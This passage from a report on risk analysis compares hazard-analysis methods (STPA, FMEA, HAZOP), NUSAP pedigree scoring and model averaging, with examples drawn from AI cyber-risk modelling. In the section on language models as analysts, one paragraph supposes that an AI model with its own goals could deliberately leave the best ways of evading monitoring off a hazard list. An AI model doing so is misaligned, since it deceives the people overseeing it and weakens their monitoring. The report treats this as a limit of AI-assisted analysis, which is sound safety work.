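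These results contradict the handbook's claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. But with only one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. A better STPA analyst might have caught the braking fault, since handing control back to the driver is the kind of command STPA examines, and a better FMEA analyst might have found some of the 11 hazards that Beer missed. The ASSURANCE teams' results suggest that two people using the same method might have disagreed just as much.

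The two methods differed less in the types of hazard they found than STPA's supporters would expect. Software problems made up eight of the 11 hazards that only STPA found, and five of the eight that only FMEA found. Only STPA added hazards involving interactions between components, and it added just two. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. Neither analyst found hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system has too little human input, although a driver can override the brakes.

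The overlap formula from the second section gives an estimated total of about 38 hazards, so there were perhaps eight that neither analyst found. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, which seems a better use of their data than deciding which method is better.

### Tests against accidents the analysts did not know about

Finding the cause of a real accident is more impressive than producing a long list of hazards. At least two studies have tested whether STPA can do this by giving analysts a system that had already had an accident, without telling them about the accident.

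The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, ran one of these tests on a nuclear reactor design. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for Finland's technical research centre, reports that analysts tried fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and several other methods, and that only STPA led to a scenario for the accident. Teikari takes this from an introduction to STPA that Leveson co-wrote.

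*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) explains that the system pumps cooling water into the reactor with a steam-driven turbine, and that no component had failed in the accident. The STPA analysts identified an unsafe command that lets more steam into the turbine when it is already turning too fast. One cause they suggested was a late signal to the controller from the switch that detects when a steam valve has opened.

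Thomas lists 14 possible causes for this one command, from a slow valve to a corrupted signal. A longer list is more likely to contain the right cause, so readers can't judge the result without knowing how many causes each team listed and how closely an entry had to match the accident to count. EPRI's research led to the conclusion that no single method, including STPA, was good enough for digital control systems. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, responded by designing a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

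Leveson considers the best comparison with HAZOP to be a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Kamran Jamal and colleagues. Before the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide went into use, an expert HAZOP team examined it and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another part of the plant, the methanator, shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

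An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before the fire. Its members had long experience of STPA but knew less about the plant than the HAZOP team did. By Leveson's account, they identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections, with less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team. They also found problems that the HAZOP had not adequately covered, involving conflicting commands and operators' beliefs about the automation.

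This is good evidence that STPA can catch something that a competent HAZOP misses. It doesn't show which method catches more, because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident. Suppose each method independently catches a random 70% of accident causes. If researchers study only accidents whose causes HAZOP missed, HAZOP will score 0% and STPA will score 70%, even though the methods are equally good.

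Independence from STPA's developers is a problem here too. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, appears to have co-written the fertiliser study. Teikari noted in 2014 that few people had published their experience of STPA without direct involvement from Leveson or her students.

### When a longer list is no safer

The extra findings may not matter much. Teikari describes a master's thesis by Y. Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant and compared the results with an earlier FMEA. Song found more hazards and causes with STPA, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

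Other comparisons support the handbook's claim better. Teikari reports that researchers from MIT and Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found every cause in the agency's existing fault trees, plus others such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. At Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant, STPA also covered all the scenarios that earlier analysts, using several methods, had found for a backup cooling system. Such results are most convincing if the STPA analysts have not seen the earlier work, because a team that has read the old list can easily include everything on it.

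Google's experience suggests that STPA is practical at a large company, though Google did not test it against other methods. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems each took a matter of engineer-weeks and together revealed hundreds of scenarios before any had caused an outage.

Their main example is a program that reduces a service's computing allowance when the service seems to use less than it has. In 2021 the program received a falsely low usage figure for a critical service. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting allowances but had paid less attention to the data it relied on. STPA directs analysts to look for this kind of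 gap.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether the analysts who found this weakness already knew about the outage. They also do not report how many scenarios turned out to be impossible or were already known to engineers. A manager choosing between methods needs those figures, because every false alarm takes time to investigate.

A convincing trial would assign several teams to each method at random and give them equal training and time. The organisers would choose past accidents regardless of which method had missed them and would count false alarms as well as hits. Eight teams of three people working for two weeks would need 48 person-weeks, a modest amount of work for an industry that relies on these methods to prevent explosions.

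Until someone runs such a trial, a team building a risk model of an AI system has more reason to use two methods than to search for the best one. For the shop's refund assistant, one analyst could use FMEA to list how the model, the payment tool and the customer database might each fail. Another could use STPA to examine the instructions that pass between these components. They should work separately and compare lists only at the end. Two analysts might find just as much by using the same method separately, and the existing trials cannot rule this out.

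### Language models as extra analysts

A language model can complete an FMEA table or work through HAZOP's guide words in minutes, so a team could easily add a third or fourth list, but people would then have to check the results. In the study of automated HAZOP mentioned in the third section, at most 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. If a model with that success rate proposes 200 scenarios, the team has to reject 126 and keep 74. Checking all 200 at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

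The share of valid scenarios does not measure coverage, because a model that lists only ten obvious hazards would score 100%. To measure coverage, researchers need to compare the model's list with hazards that the model had no access to and that people have confirmed by other means.

Past accidents make a poor test for this purpose because the model's training data may include reports about them. For example, the Dutch Safety Board published its report on the Moerdijk explosion in 2015, so a model that "predicts" a reaction between the liquid and the catalyst may only be repeating the report. A fair test needs an accident that happened after the model's training ended, or one that the company never made public.

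Running the same model several times is not equivalent to using several independent analysts, because every run may miss the same hazards. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and one run finds 60 of them. If each run missed hazards independently, five runs would together miss only 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But suppose the model never identifies 30 of the hazards, and each run misses about ten of the other 70. Five runs will then find almost all of the 70 and none of the 30.

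On average, the second run would add about nine hazards, the third about one, and later runs almost none. The team might conclude that the search was complete, when it had only exhausted the hazards it could find with this model.

Varying the instructions can help an AI model find more hazards, for example by asking it to think like a fraudster in one run and like a maintenance engineer in the next. Using a model from another company may help more. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, including safety textbooks, so the models probably miss some of the same hazards. As with a catalogue of hazards, analysts should write their own lists before they consult a model, or they will start to overlook the hazards it misses.

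Hazard analysis is also harder when the system under study is itself an AI. If the shop asks the model behind its refund assistant to list the assistant's hazards, the model will probably mention emails with hidden instructions, because people have written a lot about them. It is less likely to mention a weakness nobody has described yet. If the model misreads a certain kind of request when serving customers, it may also misread it when looking for hazards.

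An AI model might also leave something out deliberately. If it had its own goals and wanted to evade monitoring, it would have a reason not to list the best ways of doing so. Analysts could not tell from the list alone whether an omission was deliberate. Using another developer's model would reduce the problem, but would not remove it if both models had learned similar behaviour.

These problems limit what a team can conclude from a missing hazard much more than how it can use a listed one. People can check a suggested scenario on its merits, whatever its source. If no model suggests a scenario, that is only weak evidence that it cannot happen. Teams can therefore use language models to add to a list of hazards, but should not use them to decide that the list is finished or to remove entries without human review.

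Because a model is easy to rerun, a developer also has a new way to make a motivated structural choice. It can run the model twenty times with slightly different instructions and keep the shortest plausible list of scenarios. To prevent this, the developer could commit in advance to the model, the instructions and the number of runs, and give reviewers every output and the reason it rejected each scenario.

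## How does NUSAP show which assumptions are weakly founded?

Turning scenarios into a model takes many assumptions. Some are based on years of measurements and others are guesses, but they all enter the calculation in the same way, so a reader can't tell from the result which are which. In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz, who studied how governments use science, proposed a notation called NUSAP to show the difference. It is named after the five things an analyst should report about a quantity: Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing mathematical models, notes that the Dutch environmental assessment agency adopted NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty.

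### What pedigree adds to an error bar

*Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, includes among its cases an estimate of the solvent fumes given off by paint in the Netherlands. The numeral was 52 and the unit was kilotonnes of fumes in 1998. The spread was plus or minus 15%, which covered 95% of the results when the researchers ran the calculation many times with different inputs.

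Most careful reports stop after the first three NUSAP items, which are the number, its unit and its spread. The fourth item, assessment, is a short judgement of the figure's reliability. According to PBL, the Dutch agency that publishes the guidance, this can be a word such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic", or an estimate of the systematic error, which pushes every measurement in the same direction. PBL warns that people can estimate systematic error well only in retrospect, when it may turn out to be larger than the error bar.

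Pedigree is a set of scores for how the number came about. Analysts choose criteria to suit the type of information. This matrix, slightly shortened, is the one that Dutch researchers use for emissions data:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments or many direct measurements | Best practice in an established field | Compared with independent measurements of the same thing |
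| 3 | Good measure | A few direct measurements, or field data | Reliable and in common use | Compared with independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Measure of something else that is well correlated | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | Compared with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated measure | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect comparison |
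| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

To get a single figure for strength, the analyst adds the scores and divides by the highest possible total, which is 16 for four criteria. In the paint study, the average solvent content of imported paint scored 1 for proxy, 2 for empirical basis, 1.5 for method and 0 for validation:

strength = (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) / 16 = 0.28

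The volume of imported paint, which came from official trade statistics, scored 0.81.

The spread of an estimate is not a reliable guide to its pedigree. Five experts who have all read the same paper may make nearly identical guesses, which gives a narrow spread but a low pedigree score. A careful survey of a quantity that varies a lot gives a wide spread and a high pedigree score.

### Finding the weak links

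A weakly founded number matters little if it hardly affects the result. Analysts therefore plot each input on a diagnostic diagram, with its influence on the result on one axis and the strength of its pedigree on the other. Inputs that are both influential and weak fall in a corner called the danger zone. An influential input with a strong pedigree is less worrying, because its uncertainty probably reflects real variation in the world, which more research would not remove.

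In the paint study, the most problematic input was the solvent content of imported paint. The researchers also found 15 possible sources of error in the data and four ways that someone's interests could have biased the data. For example, an association of paint producers had compiled the national sales figures, and the government wanted the estimate for its policy of reducing emissions. The sales figures still scored between 0.7 and 0.8, although hardly anyone had checked them in three of the five market sectors. The matrix has no column for who supplied a number or what they stood to gain.

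Van der Sluijs and colleagues also report on an energy model with about 300 variables, which had produced scenarios for the UN's climate panel. The researchers varied the inputs from 50% to 150% of their usual values to see which mattered most. They chose 39 of them, which 19 experts scored in a workshop. Three were close to the danger zone: population, the shift of economies between types of industry, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without policies to encourage it.

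Analysts measure influence by changing inputs inside the model, so the diagram can be misleading when the model's structure is wrong. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that if the theory behind a variable is weak, the model probably represents that variable badly, and a better representation might show a larger influence. Their example is a variable for the depletion of nuclear fuel, which had very low strength and only moderate influence. A pathway missing from the model is an extreme case, because it does not appear on the diagram.

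### Scoring assumptions instead of numbers

*A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) sets out a procedure for applying the same approach to a model's assumptions. The analysts first list the assumptions made along the whole chain of calculations, including unwritten ones. Other experts check the list in a workshop, add what is missing and choose the key assumptions. They then score each key assumption and look for weak links, which are those that score low but strongly influence the result. The analysts can replace a weak assumption or rerun the calculation under several alternatives, and they should tell readers which weak links remain.

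The scale runs only from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 lies between the two descriptions in each row:

| Criterion | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical limits | Time, money and data hardly affected the choice | Without these limits, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictional or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Many alternatives |
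| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Few would |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Few would |
| Analyst's views and interests | The choice hardly depends on them | The choice depends on them |

Experts score the influence on the result separately, and there a 0 means that the assumption largely determines the final figure.

The criteria on choice space and on the analyst's views and interests deal directly with motivated structural choice. An analyst could have picked an assumption because it was convenient if there were many alternatives and somebody cared about the result, but not if there was no alternative. Kloprogge and colleagues stress that the scores measure only how much room there was for such a choice. Nobody can establish what influenced the choice, partly because analysts don't fully know themselves. This makes the method easier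 to use among colleagues, since they can give an assumption a low score without accusing anyone of bias.

### Deaths from ozone

Kloprogge and colleagues tried the procedure on two forecasts from a Dutch government report published in 2000. One predicted how many people in the Netherlands would die or need emergency hospital treatment because of ozone in the air. The calculation started with population and economic growth, then estimated emissions, ozone levels, exposure and finally the number of people harmed.

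The researchers drew up a list of 18 assumptions from documents and interviews. Workshop participants added six and judged 14 of the 24 to be important. The table gives the average scores for six of those 14, and the first four are the weak links.

| Assumption | Choice space | Analyst's views and interests | Average of all six criteria | Influence (0 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one figure, the relative risk for exposed people, makes the last step uncertain | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
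| The global background level of ozone stays constant | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The worst weather for ozone today will also be the worst in future | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Trends in emissions are harmonised across Europe | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Emissions abroad are the same in both economic scenarios | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Harm rises in a straight line with the dose of ozone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

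The assumption about emissions abroad had the lowest average score, but it fell outside the danger zone because the experts thought it affected the result less.

Three of the four weak links were among the six assumptions that the workshop added, so an analyst who scored only the original 18 would have found just one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the assumptions people forget to write down may be the ones that most need scrutiny.

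The last row covers the assumption of a straight line. The experts thought that the analyst had plenty of alternatives, and they rated this choice as more sensitive to the analyst's views and interests than any other. It influenced the result as much as two of the weak links did, but it did not count as one because everyone agreed that most other researchers would have assumed the same, which raised its average. A reviewer looking for motivated choices should therefore read the columns for alternatives and for sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests separately before looking at the average.

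### What changed as a result

The ozone workshop did not change the forecast, which the government had already published. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend scoring assumptions during the analysis, when the analysts can still act on the findings.

A later Dutch project did influence plans for further work. The country's public health institute estimates each year how much illness 14 food-borne germs cause and what that illness costs. Bouwknegt, van der Sluijs and Havelaar (2014), in *Critical Reflection on Assumptions of the Dutch Disease Burden Model*, interviewed 13 experts, who named 117 different assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers sorted these into 15 groups, and workshop participants scored each group on four criteria and on its influence on the results.

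No group of assumptions was rated both very weak and very influential. The most critical group concerned the correction for people who carry a germ without symptoms. For the cost estimate, the experts also prioritized replacing the 1999 figures on stomach illness. The institute's researchers used these findings to decide what to study next.

The grouping may have made the model look better founded than it was. The 15 groups held about eight of the 117 items each. If seven assumptions in a group deserve a strength of 0.8 and the eighth deserves 0.2, the group's average is 0.73, which hides the weak one. Some grouping is unavoidable, since scoring 117 items one at a time would take days, but an analyst could deliberately hide a weak assumption by grouping it with strong ones.

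NUSAP also led to changes in a model of *Salmonella* in minced pork. Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2010), in *NUSAP*, identified 13 key assumptions and held a workshop to score them. The weak links included assumptions about the amount of *Salmonella* on a carcass at the start of slaughter and the share of pigs carrying it during the process. The researchers say the exercise helped them redesign critical parts of the model. But they left out two of the six criteria, agreement among stakeholders and the analyst's views and interests, so their scores could identify assumptions that were implausible or had many alternatives, but not those that might have served someone's interests.

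These cases show that scoring can direct a team's attention, but not that the scores are right. Researchers could test this by scoring the assumptions in an old model without knowing how they turned out, then checking whether the low-scoring ones proved wrong more often.

### An invented example from AI

Nobody appears to have published a study applying NUSAP to an AI risk model. The method would suit such models because they depend heavily on expert judgement and on test results used as proxies. Suppose a team modelling cyber attacks needs to estimate the probability that an attacker helped by an AI model completes one step, such as breaking into a company's network. The team derives its estimate from the AI model's score on a set of hacking exercises. All scores in this example are made up.

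- Proxy: 1. The exercises have no defenders who respond, so success in them is only weakly related to success in a real attack.
- Empirical basis: 2. The team has measured performance on the exercises but has to derive the real success rate from it.
- Method: 2. Other researchers do the same, but they disagree about how reliable it is.
- Validation: 0. Nobody has compared the scores with real attacks.

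The total is 5 out of 16, a strength of 0.31. The influence is high because the expected loss is proportional to the chance of success.

The separate scores can also guide what to do next. Proxy and validation score lowest, so more exercises of the same kind would not help much. Experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling identified the same gap. Jackson and colleagues report that most tests of AI measure performance in controlled, simplified conditions, while a risk model needs evidence of what happens against opponents who adapt. They suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments in which novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI model's help. If a trial on a realistic, defended network raised proxy to 2 and both empirical basis and validation to 3, the strength would double to 10 out of 16, or 0.63.

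The same team also assumes that the steps of an attack are independent of each other. The four criteria above don't fit this well, because it is a claim about the model's structure and not a measurement. Kloprogge and colleagues' criteria fit better:

| Criterion | Test scores predict real success | Steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Practical limits | 0: a realistic trial costs too much | 1: data on linked steps are scarce |
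| Plausibility | 1: acceptable for a first estimate | 0: an AI model good at one step is probably good at the next |
| Choice space | 1: a few other measures exist | 0: there are several ways to model dependence |
| Agreement among peers | 1: some would use expert estimates instead | 2: most would assume the same |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 1: companies at risk are divided | 1: companies at risk are divided |
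| Analyst's views and interests | 1: the effect on the total is unclear | 0: it lowers the total, and the team works for the developer |
| Strength | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Independence scores slightly lower than the other assumption. The row for agreement among peers narrows the gap, because an assumption can get full marks there just for being widespread. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models of AI assume that their parameters are independent, and this is rarely justified. Without the row for peer agreement, independence falls to 2 out of 10, while the assumption about test scores stays about the same, at 4 out of 10.

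### Keeping the scores up to date

A pedigree score for an AI risk model can go out of date within months. Even a well-validated link between test scores and real attacks may no longer hold after a developer releases a model that works differently or companies change their defences.

The workshop's participants wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it. They considered this more achievable than validating a whole model against catastrophes that haven't happened. The modellers would monitor incident databases, reports on attackers and logs of how people use AI services for signs that an assumption no longer holds. The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model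 or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update.

NUSAP could supply the format for such a record. The entry for the hacking exercises might list the four scores, who gave them, when, and for which AI model. It could also specify in advance what event would require new scores. Otherwise, a developer could keep citing a score of 0.63 from a trial of an AI model it no longer sells. According to Jackson and colleagues, the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues already requires assessors to document their assumptions, so assessors would mainly need to add the scores.

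### Can anyone trust the scores?

Averaging the scores treats the steps between them as equal, but a scale from 0 to 4 only puts descriptions in order. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) explain in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a review of methods for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), that the numbers on such a scale are only labels for categories, and that analysts should not treat the gaps between them as amounts. Averaging gives an input with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 the same strength as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, although the first may have a fatal flaw and the second may only be mediocre.

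NUSAP's users partly avoid this by also showing the separate scores. In a kite diagram, each criterion has its own axis. The area up to the experts' lowest score is green, the area between their lowest and highest scores is amber, and the rest is red. A fatal flaw shows up as a patch of red. The average is still useful for deciding which assumptions to discuss first, as long as nobody uses it as a pass mark or multiplies it by a probability.

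Roger Flage and Terje Aven, two risk researchers in Norway, proposed a simpler rating in 2009 that does not use averages. They rate the knowledge behind an estimate as strong only if the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exist, experts broadly agree and people understand the phenomenon well. They rate it as weak if any one of these conditions seriously fails, and as in between otherwise. An input with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 would probably count as weak. The rating is quicker, but most estimates about advanced AI would also count as weak, so it would be less useful for deciding which to work on first. It also has no criterion for the analyst's interests.

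Neither system can widen an error bar to reflect weak knowledge. Benford and colleagues note that NUSAP does not combine the separate uncertainties into an overall uncertainty, which EFSA wants its scientists to express as a number wherever possible. A regulator with a limit of $20 million a year would learn from a strength of 0.31 that the estimate is weakly founded, but not how far above $20 million the true figure might be.

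Different people also give different scores. When EFSA tried NUSAP on an assessment of melamine, an industrial chemical, in chocolate made with contaminated milk powder, the scorers interpreted the criteria differently. They could also take "influence" to mean either the effect of a small change in an input or the effect of its whole plausible range, and these two effects can differ. Benford and colleagues conclude that scorers need precise definitions and training.

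In the ozone workshop, the experts scored seven assumptions after discussing each criterion, then ran out of time and scored the other seven alone afterwards. They disagreed more about the second seven. Discussion may have brought the first scores closer together by correcting misunderstandings, or people may have gone along with the group. Benford and colleagues describe a procedure that can help to distinguish these explanations. Experts write down their scores and reasons first, then discuss them and adjust them if they wish. Publishing the scores from before and after discussion would let readers see who changed their scores and why.

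Scorers' interests are harder to deal with than their misunderstandings. If a developer's staff score their own assumptions, they can move one out of the danger zone by generously giving it a 1 instead of a 0 on a few criteria, and nobody could prove those scores wrong. Even an honest workshop depends on who runs it. The ozone group had only five scorers after three people cancelled, and one of the five was van der Sluijs, who was running the session and had helped to design the method. He also told the group to consider policy relevance as well as influence when choosing the key assumptions, while the group working on the other forecast looked mainly at influence.

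Outside scorers would help, but people with a stake in the result may lack the technical knowledge to judge an assumption about, say, network security. Kloprogge and colleagues report a suggestion from a workshop on waste incineration that such people choose an expert they trust to score for them. For a cyber risk model, a bank and a hospital could each send a security specialist, and the developer could publish the specialists' scores next to its own.

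NUSAP cannot show that an assumption is weakly founded if the assumption is not on the list. All nine people who filled in a questionnaire after the two Dutch workshops felt that the main assumptions had been found. This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because anyone who knew of another main assumption would have added it. The fault tree experiments also showed that people notice too little of what is missing from a list in front of them.

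A team can at least write down its omissions as assumptions. In the second Dutch forecast, about the length of the growing season for plants, the experts added an entry saying that the models left out institutions such as governments and markets. Murray and colleagues set the "leak" term to zero in their cyber models, which could be entered as the assumption that the diagram shows every route open to attackers. This assumption would probably score 0 for plausibility and 0 for choice space and have a strong influence on the result, which would put it in the danger zone. The team would still not know which route it had missed, but a reviewer could ask what it had done to look for one.

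## What can be learned by comparing rival models of the same risk?

A pedigree score can indicate that an assumption is weak, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change under another one. An analyst can find that out by building a rival model, which describes the same risk with a different structure. The analyst can then report the range of results, trace the disagreement to the assumption that causes it, or average the results into a single figure.

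### One attack, two models

Imagine an attack with three steps. The attacker must break into a company's network, reach its customer database, and copy the data out unnoticed. Two invented teams agree that each step, taken on its own, succeeds one time in ten. One team treats the steps as independent, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The other team thinks that anyone who manages the break-in is probably more skilled than average. It expects half of those attackers to reach the database, and 80% of those who reach it to get the data out:

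0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04

The teams agree on how hard each step is, but their results differ by a factor of 40 because they disagree about dependence, meaning how much success at one step changes the chance of success at the next. Measuring each step separately with more care would therefore not resolve the difference.

The overall success rate could also fall outside the range of these two results. With a success rate of one in ten at each step, it would be 0.1 if the same tenth of attackers succeeded at all three steps, and zero if no attacker could manage all three.

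Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. One reason is the amount of work involved. Jackson and colleagues point out in their 2026 workshop report that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Each link the modellers add also needs a number, which may be so uncertain that the link doesn't improve the model.

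### Reporting the range

The two teams could publish both results and say that the attack succeeds between once in 1,000 attempts and once in 25. This range would show readers uncertainty that neither team's error bar includes. But the range depends on how much the models differ, and even a large set of models may differ very little.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes how 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University forecast the price of oil in 1980 using ten leading economic models. They ran each model under 12 scenarios that varied factors such as demand and economic growth, but their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested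 $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

In the reference scenario, all ten models started from the same assumptions about the world, so they represented a narrower spread of opinion than their number might suggest. Draper recalculated the forecast with all 12 scenarios, giving the reference scenario a weight of 32%, and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. The average rose to $46, further from the actual price, because in some scenarios the oil-exporting countries suddenly cut production. The wider range was still an improvement, since a price of $13 was now very unlikely instead of practically ruled out.

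Draper argues that all the information for this calculation was available in 1980. He chose the weights and the forecasting error after the event, though he reports that quite different weights led to similar conclusions. Even with his wider range, the chance of a price below $14 was only about 1%.

### Finding the assumption that matters

In a structural sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one structural assumption, keeps everything else the same and recalculates the result. In the independent version of the three-step attack, raising only the chance of reaching the database after a break-in from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the result from 0.001 to 0.005. Raising only the chance of getting the data out from 0.1 to 0.8 instead increases the result to 0.008.

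The two teams could test their disagreement by hiring testers to attack a practice network and counting how many successful break-ins reach the database. Out of 20 break-ins, one team expects about two to get that far and the other expects ten. Because these predictions are so far apart, a modest trial could show which model is more accurate before a real disaster happens.

The NRC's guidance for nuclear reactors, NUREG-1855, uses the same kind of check. Analysts ask whether any reasonable alternative would change the decision, without having to assign each one a probability.

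In the invented reactor from the first section, cooling fails once in 10,000 demands if one pump is enough and about once in 50 if the plant needs both. If the regulator allowed one failure in ten demands, the plant would pass either way, and nobody would need to find out how many pumps it needs. If the limit were one in 1,000, the plant would pass only if one pump is enough. The analyst would then have to find better evidence or assume that the plant needs both.

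Changing assumptions one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when several are wrong together. Suppose the company in the three-step attack accepts a success rate of up to 0.01. Each change alone gives a rate below this limit (0.005 and 0.008), but the two together give 0.04. An analyst who wanted the risk to look acceptable could report the separate tests accurately and leave out the combined one.

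### Averaging the models

Some decisions need a single probability. Bayesian model averaging produces one by combining the predictions of several models, each weighted by its probability given the data:

P(y | data) = w₁ P(y | data, M₁) + w₂ P(y | data, M₂) + … + wₖ P(y | data, Mₖ)

Here y is the quantity to predict, M₁ to Mₖ are the models, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. To find the weights, the analyst gives each model a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the weights of models that gave the data a higher probability relative to those that gave it a lower one.

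The method also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model. If model i predicts an average of μᵢ with a variance (a measure of spread) of σᵢ², and μ is the weighted average of all the predictions, then

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the within-model variance, which is the average of each model's estimate of the uncertainty in its own prediction. The second is the between-model variance, which measures how far apart the models' predictions are. An analyst who uses only one of the models in effect sets the between-model variance to zero.

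Draper applied this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after take-off in January 1986 because rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, just below freezing. On the 23 earlier flights the temperature had never been below 53°F, so estimating how the seals would behave required extrapolation. Draper compared six models of the chance that the main seal in a given joint would erode at 31°F, and started by giving them equal weight.

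| Model | Weight after the flight data | Average forecast of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature matters, curve A (complementary log-log) | 28% | 97% |
| Temperature matters, curve B (logit) | 29% | 90% |
| Temperature matters, curve C (probit) | 30% | 85% |
| Curve B, plus the pressure used in leak tests | 6% | 88% |
| Curve B, with an extra term that lets the effect of temperature bend | 6% | 54% |
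| Temperature has no effect | 0.5% | 5% |

The weighted average is 88%. An earlier analysis that used only curve B gave the same average, with a 90% range of 50% to 100%. Averaging the six models widened that range to 33% to 100%. The within-model variance was 0.0338 and the between-model variance was 0.0135, so uncertainty about which model was right accounted for nearly 30% of the total. The fifth model in the table contributed more than half of the between-model variance, despite its weight of only 6%, because its forecast was so different.

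Averaging did not change the practical conclusion, since both analyses implied that a launch at 31°F was far too risky. Relying on a single model could have changed it. Draper notes that some people involved in the launch decision favoured the view that temperature had no effect, and that a model with no temperature effect would, on its own, have forecast erosion at 5%.

The flight data were strong evidence against that model but barely distinguished the other five. Their curves were almost identical at the temperatures of the earlier flights and diverged only at colder temperatures. A model can therefore receive a high weight because it fits the available data, yet predict poorly in conditions that nobody has observed.

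### Where the weights come from

For the three-step attack, equal weights on the two models give

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.0205

If the analyst gives the model with dependent steps a weight of only 10%, the result is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0049

The answer falls to about a quarter of its previous value, and nothing has changed except the analyst's opinion of the two models.

Outcome data could outweigh that opinion. Suppose the analyst starts with equal weights and then learns that 100 comparable attacks have all failed. The probability of this was about 90% under the independent model and less than 2% under the dependent model. The weight on the dependent model therefore drops from 50% to about 2%, and the average drops to 0.0017. If one of the 100 attacks had succeeded, the weight would have dropped only to about 44%, and the average would have been about 0.018.

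Modellers of catastrophic AI risk don't have 100 comparable attempts to learn from. If two models estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and one in 25, five quiet years would lower an initial weight of 50% on the more pessimistic model only to about 45%. The weights are therefore mostly judgements, even if the result is given to three decimal places. The analyst should at least publish each model's own result beside the average, as Draper recommends, so that readers can apply different weights.

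### Allowing for a flawed argument

Averaging covers only the models that somebody has built. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), proposed a way to allow for the chance that a whole analysis is mistaken. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

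Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and that in this case the chance of disaster is 1%. The overall probability is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a billion would lower the total only to about ten in a million. When an analysis produces a very small number, checking the argument is therefore usually more useful than making the number more precise.

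One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected one of the bomb's two forms of lithium to contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it did contribute, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. More careful arithmetic on the other form would not have revealed this mistake.

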